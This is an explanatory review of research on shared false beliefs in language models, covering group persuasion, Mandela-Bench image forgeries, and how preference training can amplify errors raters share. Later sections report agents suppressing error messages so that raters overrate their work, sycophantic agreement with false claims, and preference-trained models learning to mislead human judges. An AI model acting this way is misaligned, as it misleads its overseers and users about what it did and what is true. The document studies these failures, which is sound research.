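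Another debate on the site concerned whose seahorse emoji looked best. One participant objected that the others were judging designs that did not exist, and that Claude had called its own version "clean and elegant". Claude Opus 4.6 then changed its vote. This looks like the Moses illusion, in which people know the right name but overlook the wrong one in a question, because Claude Opus 4.6 had shown in the first debate that it knew there was no seahorse emoji. Two staged debates between models that have since been replaced are weak evidence of how the models of late 2026 answer. But they suggest that a model can answer the direct question correctly and still accept the same falsehood when another question assumes it.

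### When models persuade each other

Models increasingly work in groups, so a model can also copy a false answer from another model in the same conversation. Xu, An and colleagues studied this with 13 models and 4,838 multiple-choice questions in *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026). Each model first answered alone, then answered again after reading a discussion in which other agents, as instructed, argued for a plausible wrong answer. In some discussions the agents all agreed with each other, and in others they had roles, such as an expert who endorsed the wrong answer or a doubter who came to accept it.

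The main measure is the share of correct answers that a model abandoned:

shift rate = questions right alone but wrong after the discussion / questions right alone

GPT-5 abandoned 27% of its correct answers after simple agreement and 31% after the discussion with roles, which raised its overall error rate from 18% to 42%. Claude 4 Sonnet abandoned 15% after simple agreement but 35% after the discussion with roles. Knowing a subject well did not protect the models much. On general knowledge, where they made few mistakes alone, they abandoned 48% of their correct answers after simple agreement.

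Xu and colleagues also tested whether the false answer lasted. They had the model summarize the discussion, then asked the question again with only the summary as background. GPT-5's shift rate after simple agreement fell to 3%, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's stayed at 49%. The corresponding results for the agents with roles are unreliable because two figures conflict. The paper reports that GPT-5 abandoned only 1.67% of its correct answers, which could not have raised its error rate above about 19%, but it also reports an error rate of 39%.

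These experiments show how easily a false answer spreads once someone pushes it, but not that models would arrive at the same falsehood on their own. The most effective instruction for resisting the group was to have GPT-4o settle on its own answer first and demand good reasons before changing it. This cut its shift rate after simple agreement from 46% to 18%, but that rate counts only questions the model had first answered correctly. The same instruction would also give a model reason to keep a false first answer.

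### Word lists for a reader that can look back

Word-list experiments that produce false memories in people are easy to run on a model. In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) gave GPT-4.1 a list of 120 words made from eight sets of related words, of the kind Roediger and McDermott used, then asked whether various words had been on the list. Some were "lures", missing words that each set brings to mind, such as "sleep" for a set containing "bed" and "dream".

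GPT-4.1 accepted 11.4% of the lures and 5.3% of the other words it had not seen. Cao and colleagues count this as a human-like false memory. The difference runs in the same direction as in people, but it is much smaller. Roediger and McDermott's students accepted 84% of the lures and only 2% of unrelated words. Two smaller models, Llama 3 and Mistral, accepted no lures.

The models also recognised every word that had been on the list, even after a break for arithmetic problems. People recall words from the middle of a list less well than those at its ends, but the models showed no such pattern. This is probably because the list was still in the model's context, the text it can consult while answering, so it could check for "sleep" instead of reconstructing what it had read, as the students had to. Such a test reveals little about whether a model has false beliefs from training, because the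 model can't consult the original training documents when it answers.

GPT-4.1 sometimes accepted new combinations of familiar items as facts, even with the list of true facts in its context. Cao and colleagues also gave it facts such as which person was in which location, then asked about new pairings of the same people and places. With 32 facts, its accuracy fell from 99% to 92% when each person and place appeared in two facts instead of one. In a much longer test with 980 invented pairs, it wrongly accepted 13% of the new pairings among the first questions and 65% among the last, when its context also contained a long record of earlier questions. It still recognised nearly all the genuine pairs.

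### Famous photographs with something wrong

*Mandela-Bench* (Bao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models check a picture or rely on what they remember of it. The researchers used an image editor to make 1,507 altered versions of 474 famous images, including historical photographs, film stills and paintings. They describe 1,359 of these as forgeries that only knowledge can expose, because each contradicts one recorded fact. In one, George Orwell, who died in 1950, appears at the 1986 World Cup final. In another, a jet airliner flies over an American election print from 1900. The other 148 are controls with an ordinary change, such as one unnamed bystander swapped for another. Two programs that look for traces of editing in the pixels did little better than chance.

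The researchers tested 36 models that can read images. The main score gives credit only when a model's explanation identifies what was added, removed or replaced, or the fact that the change contradicts, because a model could detect all the forgeries by labelling every famous picture a fake. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the best score, 55.1%, when the prompt included an instruction to check the people, objects and period against its existing knowledge, and scored 46.6% without that instruction. GPT-5.6 came second with 36.0%, and 28 of the 36 models scored below 25%.

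The top score slightly understates how well Gemini did on the real forgeries, because the total includes the controls, which contain no false fact. If all of its credited answers were for the other 1,359 images, it identified 61% of those. But when the researchers required the model to state the actual contradiction, it scored only 37.2%. They tested just two closed models and no people, so the results don't show how the strongest models perform or whether people would do better.

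Missing knowledge explains only some of the failures. Without the instruction to check, Gemini identified 79% of the objects that did not belong but only 28% of the people, and no other model reached 10% on people. Yet when Bao and colleagues asked in words whether the named person could have been there, the three strongest models answered at least 80% of the matching questions correctly. These models had the relevant facts, such as when Orwell died, but mostly failed to recognise him in the picture.

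A different set of edits removed that difficulty. In 132 photographs, the researchers replaced a famous person's face with an invented one. When they asked who was in the picture, six models named the original person at least half the time, with a high of 72.7%. One model identified John F. Kennedy in a photograph that kept his clothing and surroundings but showed a stranger's face.

That answer is understandable, since someone who recognises a famous scene can reasonably name the person at its centre without studying the face. Without a human comparison, we also can't say that people would answer differently. The models' judgments of whether the photograph was authentic are more telling. Kimi K3, an open model, could tell the invented face from the original in 55 of 119 cases when it saw the face alone. It still judged the full photograph authentic in 35 of those 55 cases, where the rest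 of the scene outweighed the difference it could see in the face.

The models' errors only partly resemble human false memory. People who think the Monopoly man wears a monocle misremember him. The models' knowledge of the Kennedy photograph was correct, but they failed to detect that the picture they were given did not match it. This error is closer to reading CHOLOCATE as "chocolate". The consequence for oversight may be the same, because a model judge that overlooks a flaw because it expects the correct version will approve it. But better knowledge would not fix this error, because the models' correct knowledge causes it.

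#### What cropping changes

To test whether recognising the scene caused the mistakes, the researchers used 145 forgeries in which the editor had inserted someone away from the main figure. This let them crop out the famous composition and keep the inserted person. Cropping also removes clues about the event, so they added a caption giving the true event and date. For comparison, they showed the models the whole picture with the same caption.

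The caption alone did not help any model identify more than two extra forgeries, and most models' detection rates fell. With the cropped picture and the same caption, Kimi K3 identified 12 of the 145 forgeries, compared with 5 for the full picture. Its balanced accuracy, which averages its success on forgeries and on genuine pictures, rose from 64% to 75%. All 21 models that usually recognised the scenes and caught at least a tenth of the forgeries improved on both measures. The 11 models that recognised fewer than half of the scenes barely improved in balanced accuracy.

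Cropping may also help by enlarging the person who does not belong. If size were all that mattered, the 11 models that rarely recognised the scenes should have benefited too. But those models identified almost no forgeries under any condition and may have been too weak to benefit from a better view, so the comparison is useful but not decisive. The uncropped pictures provide further evidence. Among the models that usually recognised the scenes, the odds of catching a wrongly inserted person in the full picture were about a third lower when the model recognised the scene than when it did not.

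Recognition is therefore a plausible cause, but of only part of the problem. Kimi K3 missed most of the inserted people even in cropped pictures. Cropping with a caption raised the number of forgeries Gemini identified from 51 to 65, but Gemini also rejected more genuine pictures, so its balanced accuracy barely changed. The strongest model in the test gained least from having the familiar scene removed.

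### Judging from memory and judging what is in view

ProtoBias, a test of programs that score computer-generated images, provides evidence against the idea that people and models both favour what is typical. If they did, human judges should be poor at spotting a typical image that is wrong. In *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026) paired an unusual image that matched a prompt with a more typical one that got one detail wrong. One prompt called for an animal beside a pond and a single small branch behind it. The correct image had a cockroach and one branch. The other had a cat, a more typical animal, but got the branch wrong.

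Six people judged 900 such pairs, choosing the image that matched the prompt better or saying that neither did. The pairs covered animals, objects and people, and the pairs of people drew on social stereotypes about religion, nationality and sexual orientation. The table shows how often the majority of the human judges, and several automatic scorers, preferred the correct image.

| Judge | Animals | People | Objects |
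|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 91% | 86% | 82% |
| CLIPScore, which measures how well image and text match | 25% | 28% | 32% |
| PickScore, trained on human preferences | 32% | 34% | 31% |
| HPSv2, trained on human preferences | 25% | 38% | 38% |
| ImageReward, trained on human preferences | 52% | 48% | 62% |
| GPT-5 as a model judge | 56% | 51% | 54% |

A scorer that could not count branches and had no bias toward either image would be right about half the time. CLIPScore, PickScore and HPSv2 did much worse than that, so something about the wrong images must have raised their scores. The researchers checked that the two sets of images were of similar visual quality, so the most likely explanation is typicality. Ties counted as failures for the automatic scorers, which may have lowered their results somewhat. GPT-5 scored near 50%, which is closer to guessing than to consistently preferring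 the typical image. Later models may well do better.

Three of the scorers had learned from human preferences but still preferred images that human judges rejected. Roy and colleagues' result is therefore a reason not to blame raters for every typical mistake a reward model makes. The people who supplied the original preferences may have cared more about which picture looked better than about how many branches it had, or the scorers may have learned a shortcut that those people never used. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, but it does show that a scorer can learn to avoid the error. After training on 12,000 pairs of this kind, a small model chose the correct image at least 91% of the time in each category.

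The human judges did well here because everything they needed was in front of them. They could read "exactly one small branch", look at both pictures and count, and their idea of a typical animal was irrelevant. A rater who reads that the Monopoly man wears a monocle has no picture to check and must rely on memory, so someone who judges the pictures well can still judge the monocle claim badly.

Most of the other results fit this distinction. GPT-4.1 had the word list available and rejected nearly nine in ten lures, while the students had to remember the list and accepted most of them. A chatbot asked about the seahorse emoji usually has no list of emoji to check, so it relies on what it learned in training. Mandela-Bench falls between the two, because the model must compare an altered photograph it can see with an original it has to remember.

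Judges don't always use the evidence they can see. Kimi K3 had the invented face in front of it and still judged most of the photographs authentic, and Prasad and Bainbridge's participants chose the wrong version of a logo minutes after inspecting the right one. The judges in ProtoBias had an easier task, because the prompt told them which detail to check and both images stayed on the screen while they chose. A rater with a picture of the real mascot beside the answer would have a similarly easy task, but only if the rater thought to check the monocle.

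## How does preference training strengthen a shared error?

Preference training can strengthen a shared error such as the monocle for two reasons. Raters may consider the true and false answers equally good but favour the one that sounds more familiar, or they may believe the false answer is correct.

In both cases, the effect follows from the training objective, which balances average reward against a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the base model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short proof of which model strikes the best balance. The proof treats each answer's probability as a number to adjust while keeping the total at one. At the best setting, moving a little probability from one answer to another brings no further gain, which gives

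log π(y) = log π_base(y) + r(y)/β + a constant

or, after taking exponentials,

π(y) ∝ π_base(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. If there are only two answers, we can divide one probability by the other to get the odds, and the constant cancels:

new odds = old odds × exp(reward gap / β)

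Training makes the answer with the higher reward more likely, and β determines by how much. If the reward is higher for the monocle answer, a large β limits the harm but does not correct the reward.

### A bonus for familiar answers

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters have a typicality bias, a tendency to prefer more typical text when its correctness is the same. They base this on processing fluency and on findings that people like what they have met often. They write the reward as

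r(y) = u(y) + α · log π_base(y)

Here u is the answer's true usefulness and α is the weight that raters give to typicality. The base model's log-probability measures typicality because the base model learned to predict ordinary text. The paper's equation also has a noise term, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when answers to the same prompt are compared.

Putting this reward into the formula for the trained model produces a factor of exp(α · log π_base(y) / β), which equals π_base(y) raised to the power α/β. The result is

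π(y) ∝ π_base(y)^γ · exp(u(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If raters give no weight to typicality (α = 0), γ is 1 and only usefulness changes the probabilities. If α is positive, γ is greater than 1, and raising the probabilities to that power widens the gaps between them.

Suppose the base model mentions the monocle in 70% of its answers about the mascot. Raters think the answers with and without it are equally useful, and none thinks the monocle answers are more accurate. If α and β are both 0.5, γ is 2. The odds of a mention start at 70 to 30, or 2.33, and training squares them to 5.44, so the trained model mentions the monocle in about 84% of its answers. If β is 0.1 and α stays the same, γ is 6 and the share rises to about 99%.

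The bonus for typicality in this example is worth 0.5 × ln(2.33), or 0.42 reward points. Training would shift the model toward the correct answer only if raters judged that answer more useful by more than this amount. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 0.42 points wins about 60% of comparisons. The correct answer would win about that often if one rater in five knew the mascot's face and the others chose at random, so a few well-informed raters could offset the bonus.

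The same bonus makes the true answer more common when that answer is more typical. If the base model mentioned the monocle in only 30% of its answers, a γ of 2 would cut this to about 16%. Typicality bias alone never changes which answer a model gives most often. It makes that answer even more common, which is useful on the many questions where the answer is right.

### How strong is the bonus?

Zhang and colleagues tested their idea on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score. They then estimated α, which measures how strongly the base model's probabilities predicted which answer received the higher helpfulness score. It was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, and both results are very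 unlikely to be due to chance.

The appendix to *Verbalized Sampling* converts these weights into predicted win rates. An answer's predicted chance of winning rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when it went from one standard deviation less typical than its rival to one standard deviation more typical. The test was designed to compare answers that were tied on correctness, so this effect, though substantial, does not show that typicality outweighs correctness.

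A second analysis used all 28,283 pairs, including those with different correctness scores, and adjusted for the difference. The estimates of α were slightly lower, at 0.46 and 0.49, so typicality still mattered when one answer was more correct than the other. But the results table doesn't include a weight for correctness, so we can't tell how large an error a familiar phrase could outweigh.

The correctness scores also came from raters. If a rater believed in the monocle, an answer that mentioned it would get full marks for correctness and could form a "tied" pair with a true answer. The test controls for how correct the answers seemed, so it can't separate typicality bias from a shared false belief. Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. A clear, well-organised answer may be both more probable under the base model and more helpful, so part of α may reflect a reasonable preference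 for clarity.

The measured α also can't be put directly into the formula, because Zhang and colleagues estimated it from the average log-probability per token, while γ uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For an answer of 20 tokens, an α of 0.57 per token corresponds to 0.57/20, or about 0.03, for the whole answer. With a β of 0.1, γ would then be about 1.3 instead of 6, and the monocle's share would rise from 70% to about 75% instead of 99%. The measured α therefore doesn't support an effect as large as the worked example's for one wrong detail in a longer answer, even though it is close to the 0.5 used there.

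In another test, described in the appendix, five base models assigned probabilities to both answers in 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets. For every combination of model and dataset, the preferred answer had the higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs. This fits a typicality bias, but base models may also favour better answers because people write them more often. The judgements in one dataset came from GPT-4 instead of people, so a preference for typical text, if that is the cause, is not limited to human raters.

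### Loss of variety

Raising probabilities to a power greater than 1 also makes a model's answers less varied, an effect known as mode collapse. When many answers are equally good, the model mostly gives the most typical one. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that told the same coffee joke five times in a row. When the request was to name a US state, the answer was California 95% of the time.

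Fiction shows the same pattern. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) found that names such as Elara and Elias kept recurring in stories by 20 models. Under ordinary prompting, two characters picked at random from one model's stories shared a first name 7.3% of the time on average.

Typicality bias could explain this loss of variety, but so could other causes. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt varied in meaning at each stage of training the open model Olmo 3. They compared a version that reasons before answering with one that answers directly.

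| Stage of training | Change in variety, reasoning version | Change in variety, direct version |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example answers | −62% | −38% |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | −4% | −23% |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | +4% | −5% |
| Share of the base model's variety left | 38% | 34% |

Most of the loss came before the models learned from any preferences. Karouzos and colleagues link the large early drop in the reasoning version to its example answers, which came from only two other models. Some of the later preference pairs came from a GPT judge, so the figures are also a poor test of whether human raters favour typical text. A model can pick up a habit from examples even if no rater preferred it. One model often wrote about lighthouses and characters called Elias, and research cited by Mozo Quesada and colleagues traced this to 3,053 stories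 in its training data.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers another explanation, which is that maximising average reward itself pushes a model towards a single outcome and the KL penalty only resists this. The results for Olmo 3 give this idea limited support. The last stage of training used no KL penalty, yet the reasoning version's answers became slightly more varied. But on a set of school mathematics problems, the same stage removed 37% of the base model's variety from the direct version. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the outcome's probability, so that common answers gain less. An answer's frequency would then be proportional to its reward, which would keep more answers in use but still favour the monocle if it scored higher.

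Fine-tuning on varied answers can teach a model to vary its own. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, trained four models on people's survey answers. Before training, three of them repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people repeated one another. With enough examples, all four came close to the human level. But Skobelev and colleagues note that the narrowing caused by preference training persists as preference data grows. Collecting more ratings from people with the same bias only measures that bias more precisely.

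Less variety in a model's answers is often an improvement. On the same school mathematics problems, the base version of Olmo 3 was right 56% of the time and the reasoning version 93%, partly because training removed wrong answers. On TruthfulQA, the test built around common misconceptions, variety in the reasoning version's answers fell by 79%. We can't tell from that figure alone whether the model settled on truths or on misconceptions.

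The main problem with strengthening a shared error is that asking the same question repeatedly becomes less informative. If a model mentions the monocle 70% of the time, ten independent answers will all mention it only about 3% of the time, so a user who asks repeatedly will probably see a disagreement. At 84%, the chance that all ten mention it is about 18%, and at 99% it is over 90%. The consistent answers then look confident, although training may have added no new information about the mascot.

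Verbalized sampling, a method from Zhang and colleagues, can recover some of the lost variety. The user asks a model for several answers and a probability for each. In creative writing, this recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety. A user who asked about the mascot this way might again see an answer without a monocle, but would still need to find out which answer was true.

### When raters believe the false answer

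A false belief has a larger effect than a preference for familiar wording, because it can make a rare answer common. Suppose that 80% of raters prefer the monocle answer because they falsely remember a monocle. The Bradley-Terry formula converts this into a reward gap of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39 points. With a β of 0.5, training multiplies the odds on the monocle by exp(1.39/0.5), which is 16. If the base model mentioned the monocle in 30% of its answers, the trained model mentions it in about 87%.

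The same calculation shows that ratings reduce the error when most raters know the truth. If 80% prefer the correct answer, training divides the odds that the model mentions the monocle by 16, so a model that mentioned it 70% of the time before training does so about 13% of the time afterward. The procedure is the same in both cases, so the difference in outcome comes from what the raters believe.

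The 80% figure is illustrative, but the replication of the visual Mandela effect study gives a rough idea of realistic values. Among people who chose either the popular false picture or the correct one, 76% chose the false C-3PO and 56% chose the Monopoly man with a monocle. Participants chose among three pictures rather than comparing two written answers, so raters might divide differently.

| Raters' judgement | β | Monocle answers before training | Monocle answers after training |
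|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers equally useful, with α = 0.5 | 0.5 | 70% | 84% |
| Both answers equally useful, with α = 0.5 | 0.1 | 70% | 99% |
| Both answers equally useful, with α = 0.5 | 0.5 | 30% | 16% |
| 56% prefer the false answer | 0.5 | 30% | 40% |
| 56% prefer the false answer | 0.1 | 30% | 80% |
| 80% prefer the false answer | 0.5 | 30% | 87% |
| 80% prefer the true answer | 0.5 | 70% | 13% |

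When optimisation is strong, even a narrow majority of raters can greatly change a model's answers. With 56% of raters favouring the monocle and a β of 0.1, a model that was wrong 30% of the time before training is wrong 80% of the time afterwards. Users of the trained model would see little sign that the raters were almost evenly divided.

Real preferences can combine both causes. Some of the 80% might remember a monocle, while others might have no memory of the mascot and choose the answer that sounds more familiar. The reward gap already reflects both groups' choices, so adding a separate typicality bonus would count part of the effect twice. The comparisons alone don't show how many raters are in each group.

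Best-of-N selection can strengthen a shared error even more, because it always picks the answer with the highest reward, however small the lead. Suppose every answer that mentions the monocle scores slightly higher than every correct one. The user then receives a monocle answer whenever at least one of the N drafts mentions it. If the base model mentions the monocle 30% of the time, the user receives a monocle answer 76% of the time with four drafts and 99.7% of the time with sixteen. Real answers also differ in style and detail, which would weaken the effect when the reward gap is small.

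The reward model may add expectations that did not come from the raters, because developers usually build it from an existing language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built from two families, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a reward model built from Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built from Llama favored "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The difference also appeared when Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the two families with identical data and settings.

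Christian and colleagues found these differences in values and did not test false factual beliefs. But if the same happens with facts, a reward model could favour the monocle on prompts that no rater had judged, because the language model it was built from had learned the belief. Hiring better-informed raters would then correct only part of the reward.

### Why the base model must be uncertain

Shapira and colleagues prove a more general result, which covers any feature of an answer and not just the choice between two answers. Let g be 1 if an answer has the feature, such as a mention of the monocle, and 0 if it does not. Written with β as the KL coefficient, their theorem is

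change in the average of g = Cov_base(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

The covariance, Cov_base, measures whether g and exp(r/β) tend to be high together in the base model's answers. Z, the average of exp(r/β) over those answers, is always positive, so training makes the feature more common exactly when the base model's answers with that feature tend to have higher values of exp(r/β).

For a feature that is either present or absent, the theorem becomes

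change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the share of the base model's answers that have the feature. The other two quantities, m₁ and m₀, are the averages of exp(r/β) for answers with and without it. In the example where 80% of raters prefer the monocle, m₁ is 16 times m₀, so we can set them to 16 and 1. Z is then 0.3 × 16 + 0.7 × 1, or 5.5, and the change is 0.3 × 0.7 × 15 / 5.5, or 0.57. This raises the monocle's share from 30% to 87%, as before.

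If the base model never mentions the monocle, p is 0 and the change is also 0, whatever the raters believe. Training can only adjust the probabilities of answers that the model sometimes gives, so raters' false memories don't affect a model that always answers the question correctly.

Being nearly certain gives much weaker protection. If a model mentions the monocle in 1% of its answers and 80% of raters prefer those answers, a β of 0.5 raises that to about 14%. A β of 0.1 multiplies the odds by more than a million, so the monocle appears in almost every answer.

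A strong false belief in the base model can survive preference training even when most raters prefer the truth. If the base model always mentions the monocle, p is 1 and the change is again zero, even if every rater knows better. If it mentions the monocle 99% of the time and 80% of raters prefer the truth, training with a β of 0.5 only reduces that share to about 86%.

Raters also get few chances to correct such a model. Shapira and colleagues show that only "mixed pairs", in which one answer has the feature and the other does not, can create a reward gap. If a model mentions the monocle 70% of the time, 42% of randomly drawn pairs are mixed. If it does so 99% of the time, only about 2% are mixed, and in nearly all the rest both answers mention the monocle, so the rater can only choose on other grounds.

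The strength of raters' preferences matters as well as their direction. When the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters' choices exactly, the average reward gap equals the average log-odds of their choices on mixed pairs. Suppose there are ten different correct answers. Nine of them each beat the monocle answer 40% of the time, but the tenth explains the mistake so well that it wins 99% of the time. The monocle answer wins most of the comparisons, but the average log-odds slightly favour the truth, because its heavy loss to the tenth answer outweighs its narrow wins over the other nine. Strong optimisation would then favour the persuasive correction, because the exponential gives most weight to the highest rewards. For the same reason, it could equally favour an unusually vivid account of the monocle.

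### How far does a result about flattery apply?

Shapira and colleagues developed the theorem to explain sycophancy, but its proof doesn't require the user to express an opinion. The feature g can be any property of an answer, so the theorem applies unchanged to a shared error. It assumes unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation, which real training only approximates.

Their experiments are harder to apply. They took factual questions from sources including TruthfulQA and added either a false suggestion from the user or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As the theory predicted, increasing N in best-of-N selection made sycophancy more common on those prompts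 and less common on the others.

These percentages do not measure how often reward models favour a shared error. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might reward agreement with a false claim because they like answers that support the user, even if they don't share the user's belief, or because they hold the same false belief. The experiment does not separate these two reasons. Scoring the same answers without the user's remark would help, because only the shared belief would still matter if the prompt simply asked what the mascot wears.

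The remedy they propose also depends on the prompt. They subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false claim, and they calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making such agreement more common. In the monocle example, their formula gives a penalty of 0.5 × ln(16), or 1.39 points, which exactly cancels the reward gap. The monocle's share would then stay at the original 30%, so the error would neither grow nor shrink.

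A program can check whether an answer agrees with the user by comparing it with the user's message. In the monocle case, the user hasn't mentioned a monocle, so the program would need information showing that the mascot doesn't wear one. A developer who had such information for every question could use it to correct the ratings directly.

### Raters who see only part of the situation

Raters can also reward the wrong behaviour because they cannot see everything an AI system did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse a rater who sees part of the system's behaviour, forms a belief about the rest, and tends to prefer whichever result seems better under that belief. They prove that if what happened fully determines what the rater sees, standard preference training with unlimited comparisons maximises how good the behaviour looks to the rater, which may differ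 from how good it is.

In one example, an AI agent has to install two programs, and the rater sees only a log of the results. The agent can suppress error messages, so if the log doesn't mention the second program, the agent may never have tried to install it, or it may have tried, failed and hidden the error. If the rater is not suspicious enough, training teaches the agent to hide errors.

Lang and colleagues also prove that a system that looks best to the rater but isn't must show at least one of two faults when compared with a system that is truly best but doesn't look it. In "deceptive inflation", it leads the rater to overestimate its work more than the truly best system does. In "overjustification", it leads the rater to underestimate its work less, but performs worse as a result. For example, an agent might fill the log with unwanted detail to prove that it had installed a program.

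The monocle example fits this analysis if we treat the mascot's real face as the part the rater cannot see. The rater's belief can be any probability distribution, including one that makes a monocle almost certain. The monocle answer looks better to the rater than the correct answer does, and the rater overestimates it more, so it meets the formal definition of deceptive inflation. But the definition depends on the rater's mistaken estimate, not on what the model knows or intends. A model that has learned the same false belief would meet it without hiding anything.

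Developers might try to correct for this by taking the rater's belief into account. Lang and colleagues tested the idea with simulated raters whose beliefs they knew exactly. The corrected method found the best action in three of four cases where standard training had failed to find it. They also proved that a small error in the assumed belief causes only a small error in the inferred values, if the ratings contain enough information to determine those values.

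Sometimes the ratings do not contain enough information to determine what the rater values, even with unlimited comparisons and perfect knowledge of the rater's belief. In the software example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. The rater's choices depend only on the average value of those two outcomes, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is, so they cannot show how much worse the rater would consider an installation with suppressed errors.

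In ordinary training, developers don't know exactly what the raters believe, which creates a simpler ambiguity in the monocle example. Raters who care about accuracy and remember a monocle will choose the monocle answer, and so will raters who know the mascot has no monocle but enjoy the detail. Both groups make the same comparisons, so this data can't determine whether training should reward accuracy or monocles. Showing everyone a picture of the mascot would separate the groups, because the raters who care about accuracy would change their choice.

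## How often do raters reward a plausible error?

Human preferences can strengthen a false answer only if raters accept it. How much this matters depends on two rates:

accepted errors as a share of all answers = share of answers that are wrong × share of wrong answers that raters accept

The second factor is the false acceptance rate. If a model is wrong 10% of the time and raters accept 60% of its wrong answers, 6% of the answers they read are errors they approve. Researchers have measured this rate, or something close to it, several times since 2023. But a rater may accept a wrong answer because it sounds confident, because there was no time to check it, or because the rater already believed it, and the rate alone does not distinguish these causes.

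### Confident and agreeable answers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes from raters. They had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with a hidden instruction to sound either authoritative or unsure. Crowd-workers marked whether each answer contained a factual error, and the researchers annotated a sample themselves to estimate the true error rate.

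The crowd-workers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did. The shortfall was larger for assertive answers and smaller for cautious ones. The researchers found fewer errors in cautious answers than in answers written without an instruction about tone, probably because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowd-workers reported more.

Another of their experiments suggests that factual errors lower an answer's score only slightly, even when someone notices them. One group of crowd-workers marked the faults in 900 answers, and a different group scored the same answers for overall quality. A factual error lowered the quality score much less than refusing a reasonable request did. Some raters in the second group may have missed the errors, while others may have seen them and not minded much.

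Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, came closer to testing false beliefs. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the idea that the sun looks yellow from space, and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. For each prompt, five crowd-workers chose between an answer that explained the mistake and one that persuasively agreed with the misconception. The workers were not the users who had stated the misconceptions, and they could not look anything up.

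Sharma and colleagues found that people usually preferred the correction, but chose the false answer more often for "harder" misconceptions, meaning those that Claude 2, a model from 2023, rated as more likely to be true. This is the pattern one would expect if people and models share false beliefs.

The evidence for that reading is weak, though. Claude 2 gave 76% of the misconceptions less than a 1% chance of being true and only 16% a chance of 5% or more, so it held few of these beliefs. Nobody asked the raters what they believed before they read the answers. The false answers came from a model instructed to deceive, and each was the best of 4,096 attempts, so a very good argument could have persuaded a rater who had no view on the sun's colour.

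Some of the hardest items are also debatable, such as the claims that learning music improves thinking and that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some of the misconceptions they used may be true. If one is, a rater who preferred the "false" answer did not make a mistake.

The preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2, which was itself trained partly on human ratings, showed a similar weakness. It scored a persuasive false answer higher than a bare denial, such as "That seems wrong to me", 95% of the time. When the alternative was a correction with reasons, it still scored the false answer higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. The researchers then used it to pick the best of 4,096 answers from a model that they had told to argue for the misconception. For about three-quarters of the hardest misconceptions, at least one of those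 answers was a correction, but the preference model picked a correction for only about a quarter.

In ordinary preference data, raters have a modest preference for answers that agree with the user. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers for 23 features and estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs had one of the largest effects, but no feature changed the chance that raters would prefer an answer by more than about six percentage points. Raters also tended to prefer truthful answers.

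### Raters with too little time

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared how often people accepted a model's wrong answers before and after preference-based training. In one task, the model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the story in front of them. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it.

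The researchers trained the story model against two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of arguments about such stories and the other on general comparisons of chatbot answers. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests of each program, because people in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in how often people approved | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
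|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The paper's summary gives the rise in false acceptance as 24.1% and 18.3%, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, people accepted about 60% more of the wrong answers in both tasks, while the models barely improved. The rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so these questions were probably harder than average.

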